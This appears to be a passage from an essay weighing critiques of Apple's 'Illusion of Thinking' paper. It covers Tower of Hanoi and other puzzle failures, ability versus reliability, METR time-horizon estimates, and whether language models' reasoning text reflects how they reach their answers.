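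If the first premise is true, then someone who can't solve the puzzle can't reliably carry out the steps. But Fraser leaves "reliably" out of his conclusion, and his second premise is only that the models did not solve the puzzle, not that they couldn't. He also doesn't say how many disks he means. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 logical steps in the right order. If he means eight disks, the argument shows at most that Claude can't reliably carry out 255 steps.

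### Zvi's replies

Zvi's main objection, which he makes in several replies, is that failing at something in one situation, test or task doesn't show a general inability. He also holds that doing something proves you can do it. In Apple's own results, DeepSeek's R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers, so by that standard it can write 255 correct moves in a row. Concluding from one of its failed replies that it can't would be a mistake.

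Zvi also replies that a model may have had too few tokens. That is true for 13 or more disks, but not for eight.

Another reply is that a failure is weaker evidence when the example is more "adversarial", meaning that someone picked it because models get it wrong. The Apple researchers chose well-known puzzles because they could vary the size, so the term doesn't fit them very well. But they kept making the puzzles bigger until the models failed, and anyone who makes occasional mistakes will fail at some size. We therefore learn little about a model from the fact that it collapses, and more from the size at which it does.

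Zvi concedes that failure is "often evidence" of inability and says its strength depends on the circumstances. He doesn't explain how to calculate that strength, but it depends on how often a model with the ability would fail, since a model without it always fails. In Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, even a model with the ability would always fail because the answer doesn't fit within the output limit, so failure is no evidence of inability. With eight disks, a model as accurate as R1 would fail about 82% of the time, so one failure multiplies the odds that a model lacks the ability by only about 1.2. In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, a model with the same accuracy per move would fail only about 7% of the time, so one failure multiplies those odds by about 14.

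So failing a short puzzle is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failing a long one. But River Crossing also requires search, so a model that fails it may be bad at planning but still able to follow steps.

### Giving the model the algorithm

Fraser's remark that the researchers gave the model the instructions fits one experiment particularly well. Shojaee and colleagues added to the usual prompt the standard algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which handles each smaller tower in the same way as the whole one. The prompt also told the model to track the top disk on each peg. The researchers expected this to help, since finding a solution should take much more computation than following one. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

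Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, drew Marcus's attention to this experiment. Mirzadeh wrote that the model only has to follow the steps, and that the researchers are not arguing that people have no limits. The researchers had concluded from the models' written thoughts that the process is "not logical and intelligent".

The experiment rules out the possibility that the models failed because they couldn't find the method. Lawrence Chan has a mundane explanation for the result, which is that the models already knew the algorithm but find it hard to carry out by hand for hundreds of moves. The reruns support this, since Claude stated the correct algorithm without help. If the failures come from a small error rate on each move, or from reluctance to write out a thousand moves, including the algorithm in the prompt should make little difference. So the experiment suggests that the models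 fail at execution, but it doesn't show whether they couldn't do the steps or didn't properly try.

The algorithm is also awkward to carry out by hand. For eight disks it runs 255 times, up to eight levels deep, and the model has to remember where it is at every level. A simpler method alternates between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. In the million-move experiment, even a small model got nearly every move right when each request contained a strategy and the current position.

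Critics had suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference only because the models had memorized it. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which takes fewer moves and is probably less familiar. They again saw no meaningful improvement. They write that the models only had to execute the steps, but the algorithm they printed is a search that tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model following it still has to find the solution. The printed version also leaves the routine for trying a move undefined and ignores its result. Taken literally, it reports no solution for any board that isn't already solved.

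A proper recipe would have been short. With four checkers of each colour, the solver moves one red checker, then two blue, three red, four blue, four red, four blue, three red, two blue and one red. There is never a choice of which red or blue checker to move, so this determines all 24 moves. Failing with that recipe in the prompt would have been strong evidence for Fraser's view, because following it takes no search and few moves. Supplying an algorithm was meant to separate following steps from finding them, and the Checker Jumping test doesn't do that.

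### Does "reliably" rescue the argument?

Fraser could put "reliably" back into the conclusion and claim only that the models can't reliably carry out long sequences of steps. Zvi's distinction between "did not" and "cannot" is much weaker against this claim. Reliability means how often a model succeeds, so repeated failures under fair conditions count directly against it. Zvi could still say that the models weren't really trying, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at eight disks even when each request asked for only a few moves.

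In this form the argument holds for the models Apple tested, at around eight disks, but it no longer shows that they can't reason. To solve the eight-disk puzzle nine times out of ten, a solver has to get 99.96% of the moves right, which allows about one mistake in 2,400 moves. Few people would say that someone who makes mistakes more often than that doesn't reason.

Some researchers care about reliability, not about the word "reasoning". Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that a system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

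### Marcus on general intelligence, and Chan's answers

Marcus treats the puzzle as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks should combine human adaptability with the power and reliability of computers. The results look embarrassing by that standard, because Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk towers and almost none of the eight-disk ones. Marcus writes that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, and that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, solved it with a program in 1957.

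Marcus admits that many people also go wrong with eight disks, but replies that this is why we invented computers, and that he has no interest in an AGI that can't do arithmetic. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, but a machine with gigabytes of it shouldn't. This last point is weak, because a language model has to keep track of the disks through the text it has written, and the computer's storage doesn't help with that unless the model can run a program.

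He is more convincing when he warns that good results on small puzzles can make people think a model has learned a general solution. Claude solved about 24 out of 25 five-disk towers. If its accuracy per move had stayed the same, it would have solved about 71% of the eight-disk ones, but it solved almost none. The drop fits the observation that Claude stopped working through the moves when there were more than about seven disks. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested it only on five disks would have been misled.

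Chan answers that a sensible person wouldn't do the task by hand. Chan would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and would write a script instead. A language model with a code interpreter can do the same, so Chan asks why a debate about AGI should consider the language model rather than the whole system. That seems a good answer to Marcus, who wants to combine human and machine strengths. Marcus objects that models don't always write reliable code, but they wrote the program for this puzzle without trouble.

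Chan also argues that reasoning comes in degrees, while many critics assume that a system either has a general method or merely recites what it has memorized. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians work by intuition and don't write formal proofs. On Chan's account, a learner may begin by memorizing a few examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb, and eventually find deeper ones that apply more widely. We should judge the learner by how well those rules carry over to the tasks we care about.

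This is a good reply to the claim that failing at eight disks shows a model isn't reasoning. It doesn't answer Marcus's practical complaint that a business can't rely on a model to solve complex problems. Chan grants that language models may have a real limit on how many steps they can carry out by hand. But Chan says that to show the whole approach is a dead end, critics would need a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and would have to explain why the limit matters for work such as programming and why further progress won't remove it.

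### Longer tasks and repeated questions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tracked such a trend. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A day's programming requires many steps that depend on one another, so Fraser's conclusion is plainly false of current models without the word "reliably".

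The comparison with the puzzles is loose, because a programmer can test code and fix mistakes, whereas in Apple's experiment one illegal move made the whole reply count as a failure. The horizons are also uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

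A model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, either. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at a success rate of 80%. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

The gap between ability and reliability also appears on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family, which shows that they had the ability. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and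 variants.

These results give some support to both Zvi and Marcus. The models often failed at things they could do, as one would expect from Zvi's argument, but a user who needs the right answer every time has the problem Marcus describes. Under Zvi's rule about adversarial examples, though, the scores are weaker evidence about everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which the Apple puzzles didn't test.

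### "Thinking" or "long output mode"

Fraser blames the AI companies for giving the technique "grandiose" names such as "thinking" and "reasoning." Zvi agrees that Fraser's alternative, "long output mode," would lower expectations, but says it makes the model sound merely more verbose and misses the main thing going on. Apple's results give Zvi some support, because the reasoning models beat ordinary models on medium-difficulty puzzles even with the same total number of tokens. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from producing more text.

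The usual names can mislead, however, if they suggest that the written text is a record of how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes several studies that cast doubt on this:

- At Arizona State University, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.
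- A study of open-source reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their thinking steps had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models retrieve something close to a solution from their training data. The extra text helps, he suggests, as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, whatever the words mean. He thinks the Apple paper exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, and that newer models have raised this limit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and attributed them to a training quirk in obsolete models, which he says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. The article reports no test of that claim.

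If a model's reasoning text isn't a faithful record of its underlying process, Mirzadeh's argument is also weaker, because neither logical nor illogical text would show whether that process is sound. Marcus uses both arguments against reasoning models, citing Kambhampati's work on misleading reasoning text and Apple's findings, but doesn't discuss the tension between them.

The questions that models get wrong also provide evidence. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 problems that call for inferring an explanation. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems R1 solved, but only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on those it failed. The researchers argue that a model that had memorized the problems would have solved nearly all of them. This result is evidence against simple memorization, but not against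 Kambhampati's hypothesis, because a system that retrieves approximate solutions could also struggle with the problems people find hard.

Zvi's "who cares?" about names is reasonable when the question is what the models can do, but the names matter more when someone reads the text to find out why a model gave an answer or whether to trust it.

### Was the abstract to blame?

Kevin Bryan thought the research team was good and blamed the media for the claim that reasoning is just pattern matching. Zvi replied that the abstract gives "the same misleading narrative" and put the blame "squarely on the way the paper presents itself". His post doesn't quote the abstract, but readers can compare the abstract with Ruben Hassid's viral post. Shojaee and colleagues' abstract on Apple's website appears to be the June text, and its wording is stronger than in the revised version.

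| Hassid's post | Abstract |
|---|---|
| The models "don't actually reason at all" | The results raise "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities" |
| They "just memorize patterns" | Makes no claim that the models rely on memorization |
| They "completely collapse to 0% accuracy" | They face "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" |
| They think less on harder problems "despite having unlimited budget" | Their effort declines "despite having an adequate token budget" |

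Zvi's charge is partly fair. The title calls the models' thinking an illusion, and the phrase "true reasoning capabilities" suggests that the reasoning may be fake. The budget was also too small for the largest towers. But Hassid's two most sweeping claims aren't in the abstract, which also says that thinking helps on puzzles of medium complexity. "Squarely" is too strong, because Hassid presented questions as a proof and described an adequate budget as unlimited.

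Shojaee and colleagues later toned down the abstract slightly, dropping "crucial" and "true" to leave only "questions about their reasoning capabilities". But they still suggest in their conclusion that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", a claim much broader than their evidence from four puzzles and a handful of models.

A reader commented on Zvi's post that machine-learning researchers routinely make the largest claims they can in preprints, and that their colleagues have learned to discount these claims but journalists and the public haven't. Chan similarly writes that "The Illusion of Thinking" overclaims no more than the average conference submission, and directs more criticism at the people who hyped the paper than at the Apple researchers.

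Chan is harsher than Zvi about the research itself. In *AI #120*, Zvi called the body of the paper "fine if unimpressive" and recommended an essay by Chan, who called the work "generally sloppy". Chan suspects that the researchers didn't look carefully at the models' replies, which could have shown them why token use fell, or think carefully about their puzzles, one of which was impossible at larger sizes. Chan also considers this ordinary for a machine-learning preprint, so the two may differ partly in how much they expect of preprints. But a more modest abstract would not have fixed these faults, which are in how the researchers ran and interpreted the experiments.
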